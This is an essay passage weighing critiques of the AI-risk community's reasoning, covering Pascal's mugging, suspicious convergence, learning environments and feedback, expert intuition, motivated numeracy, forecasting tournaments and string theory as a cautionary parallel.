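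*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces the answer Matthews kept getting when he expressed doubts. People told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighed global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. That number is Bostrom's estimate of how many hundred-year lives the future could hold if humans learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers.

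Scott Alexander quoted Matthews's calculation at length in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Suppose that giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, or one in a hundred million billion. The expected benefit is:

10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁵² = 10³⁵ lives

That is more than ten trillion trillion times the number of people now alive, even though the donation almost certainly achieves nothing. But if the donation lowers the probability by 10⁻⁵², it saves exactly one expected life, and if it lowers it by 10⁻⁶⁶, it saves far less than one. Matthews said that such probabilities were made up and that nobody understood the risks well enough to choose between them.

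He also objected that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. If a wizard announced that humanity would die out unless you gave him $10 to cast a spell, you would think he was almost certainly lying. But multiplying even a minute chance that he is honest by 10⁵² lives would make the $10 worth paying. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Ryan Carey replied in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had invented the problem as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice, and that MIRI had disowned this kind of argument for its work years before.

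Alexander attacked the smaller number by imagining a series of unlikely events. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, within a second or so, a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance Matthews had offered as a reasonable guess for the donation. People who give a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ usually mean only that something seems very unlikely.

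This rules out 10⁻⁶⁶ but still leaves a wide range, from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁵². It also doesn't show that the donation helps at all. Matthews worried that AI safety research might speed up the development of dangerous AI. If a donation has a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, the two cancel out. Multiplying by 10⁵² then turns even a tiny error in either estimate into a huge difference in the result.

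A better reply is that the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the "default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development. Someone who finds that far too gloomy can still be worried. If AI had a 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 800 million lives. Work that cut the risk from 10% to 9.99% would save 800,000 lives on average, without counting anyone yet to be born.

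A single researcher's contribution would be much smaller than that, but people often act on small chances in ordinary life. Carey quoted an estimate that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a one in 10 million and a one in 100,000 chance of swinging the election, and people don't generally call campaigning a Pascal's mugging.

So the people Matthews met had given him a poor argument for a concern that others held on better grounds. Not everyone in the movement agreed with them, either. Jeff Kaufman told the same conference in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that effective altruists should put poverty first, and *Effective altruism is a big tent* urged the movement to take Matthews's criticisms seriously. But a large estimate of near-term risk is only as reliable as the judgement behind it, and much of that comes from the people whose judgement the critics distrust.

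### Convenient conclusions

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes Matthews's reason for distrust, which was that the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". In his view, computer scientists had persuaded each other that the way to save the world was to do computer science. Another doubter, who had many friends in the movement, joked that effective altruists would be warning everyone about tubers if the fashionable jobs had been in potato farming.

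Carey complained that critics called people worried about AI ignorant if they weren't computer scientists and self-serving if they were. He added that Bostrom was a philosopher, and that Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, had come to share the worry during a sabbatical. Defenders have also pointed out that AI risk is a strange thing for an AI researcher to invent as a flattering excuse, since it implies that much of the field's ordinary work is dangerous. That reply works well for someone who builds AI systems, but less well for someone whose job is to make them safe and who would lose that job if the danger proved imaginary.

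Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, stated the suspicion more carefully and called it "suspicious convergence". He imagined an opera lover, Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver claims that the opera is best for that too. He may be right, but it would be quite a coincidence. If 100 charities were ranked on two unrelated measures, the same one would come top on both only one time in 100. If the measures are somewhat correlated, a double winner is more likely but still unusual. Fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, yet the world's best sprinter is not its best discus thrower. At the very top, training for one event detracts from the other, and many other good athletes might be luckier or better suited to throwing.

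Critics can apply this to AI safety, where people may have been persuaded partly because they enjoy the subject. Lewis mostly had other people in mind. His examples included effective altruists who accept that the far future matters most and then conclude that the poverty or animal charity they already supported is the best way to improve it. He could think of no good examples among people working on the far future, and suspected that his own bias might be the reason. He also doubted that he had stayed in medicine for the reasons he gave.

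Lewis thought Oliver could be biased and still be right. People who know the opera well might favour it because they have seen benefits that outsiders miss. One way to tell inside knowledge from bias is to check whether insiders correctly predict how wider opinion will change. Another is to compare people who heard about the opera first with people who started out caring about welfare. If only those who heard about the opera first end up recommending it, their enthusiasm probably explains the recommendation.

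### Arguments that nobody develops

The forecaster Nuño Sempere described how a community can reach a lopsided view even if every member judges the arguments fairly. A small group of intelligent people has spent years looking for arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and no comparable group has spent as long on the opposite case. People who think the arguments for catastrophe are nonsense seldom devote a career to refuting them, so their objections never get beyond a rough first version.

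Suppose a perfect search would find 20 good arguments on each side. The believers work full-time and find 15 of theirs, while the doubters spend a weekend and find four. A fair reader who weighs all 19 will side with the believers. Debates with newcomers make this worse, because each newcomer raises a different objection, an experienced believer answers it, and nobody weighs the objections together.

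Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics, whose practitioners have an answer ready for every common objection and sincerely feel they are winning. But they noted that biologists have compiled equally thorough answers to creationists. True and false views both attract devoted defenders, so outsiders should be less impressed by a large collection of polished arguments than they tend to be, but the collection doesn't count against the view. Sempere himself thought that people who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 80% had gone wrong somewhere, and his own estimate was around 10%.

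Defenders of the high estimates consider the effect minor. They argue that far more people build AI systems than worry about them, and that the builders have the time and motive to argue that their work is safe. They add that, after decades of public debate, an interested reader can find the main objections in a few minutes. That second argument works only if somebody has written the objections down in their best form. The press has carried many sceptical arguments about existential risk, but scholars have given them little rigorous treatment, roughly as Sempere's account predicts. Funders could reduce the imbalance by paying able sceptics to spend a few years on the opposing case.

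### Styles of argument that prove too much

Convergence and selection are reasons to distrust the people making an argument or the process that produced it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a test of the reasoning itself in *Galaxy brain resistance* (November 2025). "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it has lost touch with common sense. A style of thinking has galaxy brain resistance if people can't easily use it to defend whatever they had already decided to do for other reasons. Buterin compared this to requiring that scientific claims be falsifiable, because a way of arguing that supports every conclusion gives no reason to believe any of them.

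The 10⁵² argument does badly on this test because multiplying a made-up probability by an astronomical number would support the opera, the potato scare or a donation to the wizard equally well. An argument that AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within a few decades does better, because its author commits to a number and to steps that others can dispute one at a time.

Reasoning that dismisses AI risk can fail too. Alexander's title refers to people who keep adding zeros to a probability until it agrees with what they already felt. Anyone can dismiss any unwelcome conclusion this way. Alexander saw it as a founding belief of effective altruism that people should at least consider trusting a calculation when its result is strange.

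Buterin also criticized inevitabilism, the argument that something is bound to happen, so one may as well be the person who does it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI later that year. Altman may have been right, but nearly anyone who wants to build a dangerous technology can use the same argument, and so can people who join an AI company hoping to make it safer. Buterin recommended holding firm principles that a clever argument can't override and avoiding incentives that distort judgement. He advised people who want to work on AI safety not to join companies that are speeding up the most advanced fully autonomous AI.

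Firm principles block good unconventional plans along with bad ones. They may still be worth following when a decision is hard to reverse, such as taking a job that helps to build AI, but they are a poor reason to stop thinking about a possibility.

### Motives on every side

Matthew Graves, who wrote the reply to Cegłowski for MIRI, used two imaginary clowns to explain his distrust of outside arguments. One says that 2 + 2 = 4 and the other says that 2 + 2 = 5. Mocking them for being clowns works equally well against both, but showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. Graves said that an argument is useful if it is more likely to succeed when its conclusion is true.

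By that standard, psychological patterns of error are a poor guide to rare successes. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost, and would have done better to study the engineering. Graves made the same point about Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose high-yield wheat may have saved a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, almost any comparison with earlier people who made such claims would have counted against him. Outsiders who dismiss every unprecedented success in advance do little harm when experiments are cheap, because a trial will soon correct them, but Graves thought the same habit would be fatal when experiments are expensive.

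Graves accepted that an idea's seeming strange or crankish is some evidence against it, but he held that this evidence loses most of its force once people have heard the argument and can judge it for themselves. He also listed five propositions and said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's case if he gave up any one of them. Two of the five were that an AI system could grow more powerful without growing more benevolent, and that a general problem-solver would be simpler to build without empathy than with it. Cegłowski's remarks about religion and megalomania have no bearing on either proposition.

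His clown test and the Bayesian example both compare how often something happens when a claim is true with how often it happens when the claim is false. They differ in who does the judging. Readers gain little from knowing how much the community enjoyed an argument if they can check the reasoning themselves, but otherwise they have to rely on the community's judgment and ask how often it accepts bad arguments. Many people are somewhere in between, able to follow the argument but as enticed by it as the researchers were, so they have reason to distrust their own sense of being convinced.

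They should apply a discount to the researchers' opponents as well. AI companies profit if the public thinks their products are safe. Engineers would rather not believe that their work endangers anyone, and academics have long risked looking foolish if they took talk of AI catastrophe seriously. Safety organizations raise money from worried people. The discounts needn't be equal, because people who accept a conclusion against their own interests, like the reluctant community in the table, deserve more weight. Yudkowsky, for instance, set out to build advanced AI before he decided it was dangerous. MIRI's staff say the organization lost its first large donor, Peter Thiel, because he found it too gloomy.

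In 2015 Matthews distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, and he reasoned that if AI were really so important, more than one small community would be preparing for it. In 2026 he wrote that he had been plainly wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would transform society, and that he now had much more trust in the people who had predicted it. A determined debunker could explain this change of mind too, since Matthews had by then left journalism to work for a foundation that funds AI safety. But the progress of AI between 2015 and 2026 is evidence that anyone can examine without knowing who employs him. It is stronger evidence for the prediction that AI would matter a great deal than for the prediction of catastrophe, and Matthews noted that the people he had met in 2015 still disagreed about catastrophe.

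## What feedback corrects, and whether intelligence can replace it

An appealing mistake does little lasting harm if something soon exposes it, as losing a game does in chess. The critics' case therefore depends mainly on whether the problems clever people like give little feedback, and whether clever people go wrong without it. Psychologists have studied both questions for decades, though in doctors, forecasters and survey volunteers rather than people who think about AI.

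### Kind and wicked environments

The medical writer Lewis Thomas told of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. The physician believed he could detect the disease by feeling the tongue, so he went round the ward feeling patients' tongues, and the ones he picked out later fell ill. He did not wash his hands between patients, and Thomas judged him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary.

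The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this doctor in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is missing, poor or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can tell which judgement each outcome tests. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's contrast between a meteorologist, who soon finds out whether it rained, and a doctor in an emergency room. The emergency doctor also knows a great deal, but has to decide quickly and may never hear what happened to the patient. The typhoid doctor got quick and frequent feedback, but it made him more confident in a false theory with every patient he infected.

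Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the idea more precise in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a manager who hires people based on a test. If she rejects everyone with a low score, she never sees how well the low scorers would have worked. If she gives the people she hires excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. If the best candidates stop applying because the local university has lowered its standards, her past experience will mislead her until she notices.

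Random error is less of a problem. A noisy test makes each prediction unreliable, but the manager can still learn how useful the test is by watching enough people. Watching more people won't help if the low scorers are always missing. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar gap when people predict beyond the range of what they have observed. An engineer who has seen a hundred short bridges carry traffic has good evidence about the next short bridge and much weaker evidence about one ten times as long. Anyone who uses today's AI systems to draw conclusions about far more capable ones faces the same difficulty.

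People can also make their own environment wicked. Managers who drop a new process after one bad result never learn whether the result was bad luck. Psychologists call this error the hot stove effect. A research community that abandons an approach after an early failure may believe for years that the approach was hopeless, because nobody is trying it any more.

### Which experts to trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. The two psychologists worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the paper they wrote together, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships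 between what the expert can observe and what happens next. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies have both valid cues and the chance to learn them. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders have no such cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. A fire commander in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage may have valid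 cues, but has never had a chance to learn them.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on expertise in many professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. These lists don't divide abstract work from practical work. Mathematicians did better than admissions officers, who make decisions about real applicants. Astronomers can't experiment on a star, but stars behave regularly and astronomers find out whether their predictions were right. The feedback premise is therefore wrong as a general claim about subjects that reward reasoning. A critic has to show that a particular subject lacks regularities, or that people working on it seldom find out when their judgments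 are wrong.

Expertise can also differ from task to task within one job. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices but much worse at recognizing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the norm, and that it leads to overconfidence. A financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements about a company, and may carry the resulting confidence over to long-term judgements, for which feedback is late, rare and ambiguous. Someone who builds AI systems and sees every day whether the code works could make the same mistake when predicting what AI will do in 2050.

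How confident people feel is a poor guide to whether they are right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. Confidence tends to depend on how well the pieces of a story fit together rather than on how good the pieces are, so people can become very sure of something from flimsy, repetitive evidence. A group that has refined a theory for years without testing it would probably feel especially sure of it.

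Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. AI safety researchers mostly write their arguments down, so colleagues can check them for gaps. But written arguments still rely on judgement to decide how likely a premise is or which considerations matter most, and the two conditions apply to that judgement too.

People can also improve such judgements without feedback. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model was fitted only to the clinician's opinions, never to the correct diagnoses, so its advantage must come from applying the clinician's rule consistently.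 People who reason without feedback can remove some of their inconsistency in the same way, but they can't discover that the rule itself is wrong.

### Why one result teaches so little

Even accurate feedback takes time to show who is good at something. Suppose one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and you are equally likely to have met either. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that you have met the better one by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each wrong forecast multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

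| Record | Odds that this is the 90% forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0 right out of 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 9 right out of 10 | about 10 to 1 |
| 18 right out of 20 | about 92 to 1 |
| 12 right out of 20 | about 1 to 505 |

One success is weak evidence of skill, because the weaker forecaster would probably have succeeded too. A failure is more informative, though many good forecasters would still fail once. After 20 forecasts, there is hardly any doubt about whether a forecaster is the stronger or the weaker one. A weather forecaster can make that many in three weeks, while someone who makes one testable prediction every five years needs a century.

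The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent. Twenty predictions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one, since a single surprise could make them all wrong. Someone who makes one spectacular correct prediction may therefore deserve more trust than before, but only slightly more than others who would probably have been right too. If thousands of people make bold predictions, some will be right by luck and will find it hard to tell that luck from skill.

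### How errors build up in a long argument

People who can't test a conclusion often reach it through a series of steps. If an argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument works is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So an argument can be more likely to fail than to succeed even though every step looks sound. Small differences in the reliability of each step also change the result greatly. A ten-step argument has a 60% chance of being right if each step has a 95% chance, but only an 11% chance if each step has an 80% chance. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 90% and 95% certainty, and it is slow to learn from experience. It would take about 270 graded steps on average to tell a reasoner who is right on 95% of steps from one who is right on 90%, with the 92 to 1 confidence in the table.

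Feedback helps by testing a chain of reasoning partway through. If an experiment confirms the first five steps, only five uncertain ones remain, and the chance of success rises to 59%. If the experiment contradicts one of them, nobody wastes time on the rest. In mathematics, colleagues provide this feedback by checking proofs. A proof with a hundred steps, each 99.99% likely to be right, is still 99% likely to be right overall.

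These sums need care when people apply them to an actual argument, because a long list of premises may contain only two or three that anyone seriously doubts. Cegłowski broke Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence into six premises, and six independent premises at 90% each have a 53% chance of all being true. But one of the six was that thinking minds exist, which few people would put as low as 90%.

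The steps may also be correlated. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the first step has a 90% chance and each of the nine others has a 98% chance once the earlier ones hold, the argument has a 75% chance rather than 35%. That might happen if all ten steps depended mainly on the same fact. Correlation can also lower the result, possibly to zero, if what makes one step true tends to make another false.

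Several arguments may also lead to the same conclusion. Three independent arguments that each have a 35% chance of being sound give a 73% chance that at least one is. This reply is weaker if the arguments share a premise. If that premise is only 50% likely to be true, and each of the three arguments has a 70% chance of being sound when it is, the chance that at least one is sound falls to 49%. Advocates with many arguments for one conclusion should therefore check how many would survive if a single assumption failed.

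Dividing an argument into stages can also produce a low probability for almost anything. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed, because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong enough to have much better than even odds at the sixth. Yudkowsky called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People can also inflate a probability by listing many ways a disaster might happen. If they list ten and give each an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%.

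A long, untested argument is a poor reason to be confident in its conclusion, but its length alone doesn't show that the conclusion is improbable. Two honest people can follow the same steps and estimate the probability that the conclusion is true at 10% and 70%, and without feedback neither has a quick way to learn who was closer.

### Whether clever people notice their own errors

A well-known puzzle suggests that able people catch their own mistakes only some of the time, so they may still need outside correction. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, with the bat priced exactly $1 above the ball, and the puzzle asks for the ball's price. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard got it wrong, compared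 with about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Ability helped a good deal, but many very able students still missed a mistake they could have caught in a few seconds by adding up the prices.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports a study in which participants read short descriptions of common biases and said how prone they and other people were to each. More able participants had a blind spot at least as large as everyone else's, and if anything slightly larger. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than people who had it.

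The New Yorker covered this research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", which went well beyond the findings. A reader complained on LessWrong, in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, that West and colleagues had twice pointed out that most cognitive biases weaken as ability rises. The blind spot was an exception. *Overemphasized “g”* cautions that correlations between intelligence and bias are low across the literature, but that the tests of bias may be unreliable, which would prevent them from correlating strongly with anything.

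Later results on the blind spot were mixed. In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found no link with verbal ability and a small negative one with mathematical ability. Like West and colleagues, though, they relied on self-reported test scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, gave 1,057 people a reasoning test in two experiments. Those who scored higher had a somewhat larger blind spot in both. The correlation was 0.20, so differences in ability accounted for about 4% of the variation.

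Mandel and colleagues tested whether able people are right to think themselves less biased by measuring six biases directly. Those who scored higher on the reasoning test were less prone to three of them, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. But with one exception, people who thought themselves less prone than others to a particular bias did not show less of it. The blind spot may also come partly from how the questions are asked. Researchers tell participants that people in general have a bias and then ask them to rate the average person, so participants may give a high rating only because they believed what they had just read.

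Experience may not help either. *Biases in ecological research*, a survey of scientists, found that ecologists saw much less risk of bias in their own studies than in those of others in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Senior scientists may really be more careful, but the survey measured only their opinions of their work, not its quality.

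### Motivated numeracy

A more troubling possibility is that intelligence makes bias worse by helping people to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully, and then presented the results of an invented study. For some people, the study was about a skin cream. For others, it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, with results like these:

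| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the ban was associated with less crime. The ban looks harmful at a glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of cities with a ban where crime rose. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings reversed, which reversed the correct answer. Most participants (59%) got the answer wrong.

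More numerate people did better on the table about skin cream regardless of their politics, but on the table about guns, numeracy helped mainly those whose politics fitted the correct answer. On the gun table, people whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues thought that numerate people settled for the obvious answer when it suited them and did the harder calculation when it didn't. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* interprets this as showing that politics affects whether people bother to reason, rather than distorting their reasoning once it starts.

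A community could easily fall into the same habit. If its members examine every objection to their theory closely but accept supporting arguments with little scrutiny, the overall result may be lopsided even if each check is excellent. However, the difference between the two gaps was imprecise, at 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so confidence in it depended heavily on whether other researchers could reproduce it.

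Most researchers who tried to reproduce the effect could not. Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure in 2017, though a guest post on Kahan's own site, the Cultural Cognition Project (*Key Insight*, 2017), questioned whether their study was close enough to the original to count as a replication. Kahan and Peters also objected that failed replications had used small samples that didn't represent the American public. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that had reproduced the effect, in Australia, six studies that had failed to find it, and three with mixed results. To address the objection about samples, they tested a representative panel of 2,355 Americans on five political topics, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable.

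People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and their advantage was almost the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the trend was reversed, with less numerate people 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them and more numerate people only 2 points more accurate. However, this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

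Other studies leave some room for the original idea. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found no motivated numeracy when they grouped 1,000 adults by political identity, but did find it when they grouped them by their prior beliefs about guns and crime. Numerate people may therefore be defending an opinion rather than a party, and they may have had reasons for that opinion. Hutmacher and colleagues (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, found that more numerate people were less biased when they judged studies of mask mandates. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that people who reasoned better were generally more inclined to accept the scientific view on controversial topics.

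The evidence is now against the claim that intelligence usually makes people more biased. But Stagnaro and colleagues also found that numeracy didn't reduce political bias. More numerate people made fewer mistakes overall but still leaned towards the answer they preferred. If everyone in a group leans the same way, adding able people who share that leaning will remove many careless errors but not the shared bias.

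### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that ability improves judgement about the future comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader leaving office by a certain date. The researchers scored them with a version of the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. In the simplest version, the penalty for an 80% forecast is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

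In 2015 Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people had made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so skill was involved as well as luck. The more accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics. Forecasters also tended to be more accurate if they were trained in probability, worked in teams, spent longer on a question or revised their forecasts more often. In *Superforecasting*, published the same year, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving was roughly three times as powerful as intelligence in predicting who would join the top group.

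In an earlier study, published in 2005, Tetlock found that experienced political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained people who read the newspapers, even though the experts were highly educated and many were no doubt very clever. The tournament forecasters did better, but they received regular scores and also answered questions with much shorter deadlines, usually within a year or so. Events that soon are easier to predict than events ten years away, so the two studies together can't show how much of the improvement came from the scoring and how much from the easier questions.

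Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's experts as evidence that long-term political events are effectively unpredictable, which was probably too strong a conclusion. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This suggests that some slow developments are regular enough for specialist knowledge to improve forecasts, even when the outcome isn't known for decades.

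Ability helps in some tasks even without feedback. The numerate people in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues answered a single question, never learned whether they were right, and still did better than others. But the table contained everything they needed, and the question had one correct answer. Tournament organizers also help forecasters by choosing questions with a clear meaning and a fixed deadline. A group that has to decide for itself what to ask, what evidence matters and when a prediction has failed gets none of that help. Researchers could isolate the effect of scores by giving them to a random half of the forecasters and withholding them from the rest, using the same questions for both.

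### Groups that reason for years without a score

None of these studies followed a community that discussed one question for a decade. Most participants worked alone, for less than half an hour, on problems that someone else had chosen. Members of a community have time to read each other's work, and someone will notice if a colleague has misread a table or got the price of the ball wrong. A group of able people should therefore do better on errors of that kind than the experiments suggest.

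Errors that everyone shares are harder to catch. Many people in the rationalist community have tried to train themselves out of bias, and an open-minded style of thinking predicts better performance on most tests of rational judgement. But according to the editorial *Metareasoning*, this style does not predict less myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks. Psychologists find this puzzling, because open-mindedness ought to reduce exactly this bias. A community could therefore be better than its critics at probability, logic and statistics but no better at doubting its own main beliefs.

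The critics' premise about error is partly right. When nothing tests their conclusions, talented people keep many of the advantages of their ability, but they lose the means of finding out which conclusions are wrong, and their confidence is little help in identifying them. None of the research shows that most of these untested conclusions are false.

Such a group can get some feedback by predicting smaller events that will happen soon, or by testing the premises of an argument whose conclusion can't be tested yet. Hogarth and Soyer found that people made quite accurate judgements about probabilities that usually confuse them once they could watch a simulation produce one outcome after another. Yu and Opfer raised accuracy on the gun-control task by 75% by drawing the figures on two lines of equal length, and this helped whether or not people liked the answer. But practice on questions that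 are answered soon helps with those that take much longer only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. A good record of predicting next year's elections is some evidence of sound judgement, but much weaker evidence that the same person can foresee the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

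## What happened in fields that reasoned ahead of experiment

Psychologists haven't followed a community that argued for decades without a test, but several academic fields have worked that way for long periods. In some of them, researchers were eventually able to test their ideas. The histories of these fields are evidence about the error premise, the claim that able people drift into error when nothing corrects them.

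### Von Neumann's warning

John von Neumann argued in *The Mathematician* (1947) that mathematical ideas usually begin in experience. Newton developed calculus largely for mechanics, and Kepler's early work on volumes came from measuring kegs. But once a subject is under way, mathematicians choose their problems and judge their results mainly by beauty. Von Neumann thought this became dangerous when a subject was two or three steps removed from anything observed. It could then split into insignificant branches and become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities".

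He thought a subject's distance from observation was harmless if neighbouring subjects were in closer touch with observation, or if people with exceptionally good taste influenced the subject. Otherwise he saw only one remedy, bringing in fresh ideas from experience. An outsider can look for the neighbouring subjects but can hardly judge the taste, because the people best placed to recognize it are usually those who share it.

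The decay von Neumann warned about can happen even when every theorem is correct, because a mathematician working far from any application can prove results that nobody needs. Critics of AI safety usually have a different failure in mind, in which people come to believe false things.

Von Neumann also knew that loose reasoning sometimes works very well. Mathematicians had no rigorous account of calculus for more than 150 years after Newton, yet he ranked their work among the best ever done. Many of them were applying calculus to planets and pendulums, where a bad method would have given a visibly wrong answer.

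He thought theoretical physicists were better protected than mathematicians, because most problems in theoretical physics came from experiments. A mathematician who gets stuck can turn to something else, but a physicist whose theory contradicts a measurement has to resolve the contradiction.

### String theory

String theorists have had to work without much of that protection, which is why Cegłowski compared AI risk to their subject. They propose that particles are vibrations of tiny strings in a space with extra dimensions. Many physicists took up the idea after 1984, when Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that a feared inconsistency cancelled out. The theory seemed able to unite gravity with quantum mechanics. But detecting strings directly would probably require energies of around 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts, and the most powerful particle collider reaches about 10⁴.

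Three physicists wrote well-known books criticizing how their colleagues had responded to this shortage of evidence. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), Lee Smolin put much of the blame on the sociology of string theorists, whom he described as a close-knit community that was very sure of itself, took little interest in outsiders and dominated hiring. He found that many of them believed Stanley Mandelstam had proved the theory free of infinities, although the proof covered only part of the problem. They could have discovered this in a library, without an experiment, but the community had not made that check.

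Peter Woit's *Not Even Wrong* (2006) focuses on string theory's lack of predictions. String theorists had hoped for a single solution that would explain the masses of the known particles. Instead they found perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, so many that it is hard to name an observation that would count against the theory.

In *Lost in Math* (2018), Sabine Hossenfelder criticized physicists for using beauty as a guide, in string theory and well beyond it. Many physicists disliked theories with unexplained numbers that were very large or very small. A theory called supersymmetry could avoid such numbers by giving each known particle a partner, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to find these partners. Experimenters there found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the partners. The partners might still exist at higher energies, but the argument from beauty had given physicists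 reason to expect them within the collider's reach.

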